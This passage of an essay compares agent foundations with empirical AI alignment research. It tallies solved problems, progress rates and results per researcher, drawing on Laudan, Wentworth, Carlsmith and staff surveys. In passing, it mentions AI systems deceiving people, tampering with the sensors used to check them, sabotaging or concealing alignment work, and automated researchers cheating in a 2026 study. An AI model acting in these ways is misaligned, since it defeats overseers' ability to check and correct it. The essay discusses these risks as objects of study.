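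There is some sign that agent foundations connects to existing models. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of predicting a sequence by considering every pattern a computer could generate and favouring the simple ones. One theorist predicted that language models would be fairly good at this kind of prediction without special training, and they apparently are. The connection is very loose by the theorist's own account, and it concerns prediction, not goals or correction, but it does show that theorists can make predictions about existing models if they try.

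The field's history also supports the move to experiments. Some early theory assumed that an agent had unlimited computing power, or a sharp boundary between itself and the world. Demski and Garrabrant tried to drop the assumption of a sharp boundary, but mostly found new problems. Neural networks have limited computing power, and researchers can inspect and alter their internals. Once such systems worked well, it made sense to study them directly. Even Davidmanheim (2023), who defends the mathematical work in *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety*, grants that events had largely overtaken it.

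Davidmanheim nevertheless thinks that foundational work helps experimenters, because many of their projects investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier. The indirect benefits of this work include "deconfusion", or making it clearer what the problems are. Soares and Fallenstein's warning about deception is a reasonable example. Laudan's count misses this contribution because it credits only those who solve a problem. On Shan's account, posing useful problems is also part of progress. But it is hard to show that experimenters wouldn't have noticed deception anyway, once they had models that deceived people.

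### Easy problems and visible results

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth offers another explanation of why empirical research has done so well. He thinks most researchers work on easy problems, whether or not solving them is necessary to prevent a disaster for humanity, like the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

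Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice looks for a way to make an AI system reveal what it knows. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a human judge. He soon has some small results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80 per cent of the first group leave but only 20 per cent of the second. After two years, two people are still working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, so 94 per cent of the remaining field works on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

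A tally of solved problems counts the same visible results that keep Bob employed. If Wentworth is right, we should expect empirical research to lead the tally even if it has made no progress on the problems that matter most, so its lead can't refute Wentworth's view. The story of Alice and Bob can't show that Wentworth is right either because, as Wentworth acknowledges, selection would produce the same pattern if the easy problems were the important ones. Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers are looking in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments.

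The essay does give one good reason to think some hard problems are different in kind. A third newcomer, Carol, notices that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check its work. In the worst cases its failures would look like successes, so people couldn't learn from them by trial and error. Carol sees no way to start on this problem and turns to something easier. Experiments on small models can reveal some kinds of tampering, but only if researchers have a reliable way to find out what really happened.

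Later reviewers of Wentworth's essay disagreed about its value. One thought much of the supposed searching under streetlights was sensible, because researchers should consider how likely they are to make progress, and said the essay was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Another found the account of people flinching from hard problems insightful, but thought researchers with good taste could also do great work by following their curiosity.

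Selection probably affects theorists too. People who enjoy elegant mathematics may choose the version of a problem that yields a theorem and leave the untidy part to others. Wentworth's proposed remedy, recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc, might help with difficult mathematics, but it wouldn't obviously correct this bias.

People may also have read too much into MIRI's decision to stop. A reader of Wentworth's essay suggested that when MIRI effectively declared defeat, many concluded that any similar approach was doomed. But MIRI's complaint had been about the whole field.

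### What people can judge

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. For some work, they only need to check whether a number, such as a model's rate of sycophancy, has improved. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, a broader category than Kuhn's, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, or whether a proof is correct. In conceptual research, they have to think and argue because they can't rely on experiments or proofs. Carlsmith finds humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker in conceptual areas, such as philosophy and attempts to foresee the future.

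Carlsmith puts most empirical alignment research in normal science. Agent foundations is a mix, because Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science and work on the nature of agency as conceptual research. Logical induction involves both. A mathematician can check its proofs, but it is a conceptual question whether resisting exploitation is the right standard for good reasoning about unproved statements.

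This affects the tally because we can credit a solution only if we can recognise one. The one problem that agent foundations has solved in its own terms came with a precise criterion, as did the ten failures in the 2026 study. Differences in how easily outsiders can judge each field may explain some of the gap in the score, but they can't explain most of it. Theorists themselves list corrigibility and the choice between $5 and $10 as open, so the tally doesn't leave out solutions that they believe they have. The difficulty of judging conceptual work is more likely to have slowed the theorists down, since they had no quick way to discover that an idea was wrong.

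Carlsmith expects that people will need more conceptual research to build superintelligence safely, but is cautiously optimistic that empirical work could produce AI systems able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Those systems could then help with the conceptual problems. Experiments could also improve how people judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people spot them.

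If this plan works, someone who thinks agent foundations has the more important problems could still favour doing experiments first. The plan fails if the AI researchers sabotage the work or conceal their best ideas, which Carlsmith regards as a serious risk. The automated researchers in the 2026 study cheated, which gives some reason for concern.

### Results per researcher and per dollar

Agent foundations has always been a small field. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 620 full-time equivalents at active technical AI safety organisations. Eight of them (1.3 per cent) are in agent foundations: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. MIRI's entry adds ten more until 2024. The groups listed under interpretability and the safety of language models have 204, and much of the rest also does experiments.

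These figures are rough. McAleese found the organisations with an AI search tool and estimated their staff numbers from their websites. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 and 40 people. A reader pointed out that the method misses academics who work on AI safety outside dedicated organisations. Small groups are also hard to measure. Alex_Altair, correcting an entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, put the group that became Dovetail at an average of two people that year.

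Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates staff by topic instead of by organisation. It lists more than 500 people in "iterative alignment", which means improving models by adjusting their outputs, and notes that most of the AI industry funds this work. It lists three people for the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents, and between one and ten for research on agents that modify themselves. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each topic, but the difference in scale is too large to be explained by that. The review has no figure for agent foundations as a whole, but in *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) planned for about 35 people at a 2026 conference on the field.

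Person-years are a better divisor than current staff numbers, because people who have since left did much of the theoretical work. We can estimate person-years by multiplying each group's staff in McAleese's table by the number of years the group had existed by 2025. For MIRI, we count ten people from 2014 to 2023. This gives about 140 person-years for agent foundations and about 860 for interpretability and language-model safety combined.

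| Test | Agent foundations: solutions per 100 person-years | Empirical research: solutions per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5/1.4 = 3.6 | 6/8.6 = 0.7 |
| Own terms | 1/1.4 = 0.7 | 4/8.6 = 0.5 |

By this count, agent foundations has done better per researcher. Its advantage is large on the lenient test, where empirical research would match it only if experimenters had used less than 1.2 times the theorists' effort. On the own-terms test the advantage could easily disappear, because empirical research would be ahead if its true effort were below about 560 person-years. The estimate of 860 may be too high, since it assumes that every group was always as large as in 2025, but it also leaves out the industry teams that Arb Research counts and many experimenters whom McAleese lists under other headings.

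Comparing the two fields per dollar is harder still. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives some older totals, including about $9 million for all AI safety in 2017 and about $40 million from the effective altruism movement in 2019, but these don't separate theory from experiments. Experimenters need more computing power than theorists, so a comparison per dollar would probably favour agent foundations even more than a comparison per researcher would.

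A funder can't learn from either ratio what the next researcher would achieve. The first few people in a field may solve its easiest problems and leave much harder ones for later researchers. A small group with five partial results may therefore have a high average and still be stuck.

### What to accept and what to pursue

Laudan distinguished between accepting a research tradition and pursuing it. Someone training a language model in 2026 should accept empirical research as the better guide, because it has methods that measurably reduce bad behaviour and agent foundations has hardly any that apply. For AI far more capable than people, neither field has a method that anyone should accept, but we can still ask which field is worth pursuing.

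Laudan's rule for pursuit favours the tradition with the highest rate of progress. On the lenient test, agent foundations had all five of its results by 2019, while the empirical results on the list date from 2024 and 2026. With nine problems, the scores are:

| Year | Agent foundations | Empirical research |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| 2026 | 2 | 4 |

Between 2019 and 2026, empirical research gained nine points, while agent foundations lost three because empirical research solved problems that it had not. The rule clearly favours empirical research in 2026. In 2019 it would have favoured agent foundations, but this list includes no new solutions from theorists in the seven years that followed. The list may have missed some. The forum LessWrong's index of agent foundations posts includes 2026 work on condensation, a theory of concepts, and on ways to extend logical induction.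 Even so, a newcomer who followed the rule in 2019 would have got poor advice.

Von Eckardt objected to this rule with cognitive science in mind, and the alignment case suggests two reasons for caution. A rate of progress describes the past, and a few results can change it completely in a small or young field. It also doesn't account for how many people already work on each approach. If ten people moved from the other technical groups in McAleese's table to agent foundations, those groups would lose 1.6 per cent of their staff and the number working on agent foundations would more than double.

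Whether the ten should move depends on what they could do there. Davidmanheim argues that people suited to mathematical work wouldn't necessarily be as useful in machine learning, so the two fields compete for researchers less than one might think. Davidmanheim also points out that nobody knows how much time is left. If very capable AI is only a few years away, a theory that takes decades to develop will be too late, and even Davidmanheim doesn't expect agent foundations to make AI safe within a few years. The case for theory is stronger if there is more time, or if governments secure more. It would also be stronger if theorists could say in advance which result, on real models or on paper, would persuade them that an approach had failed.
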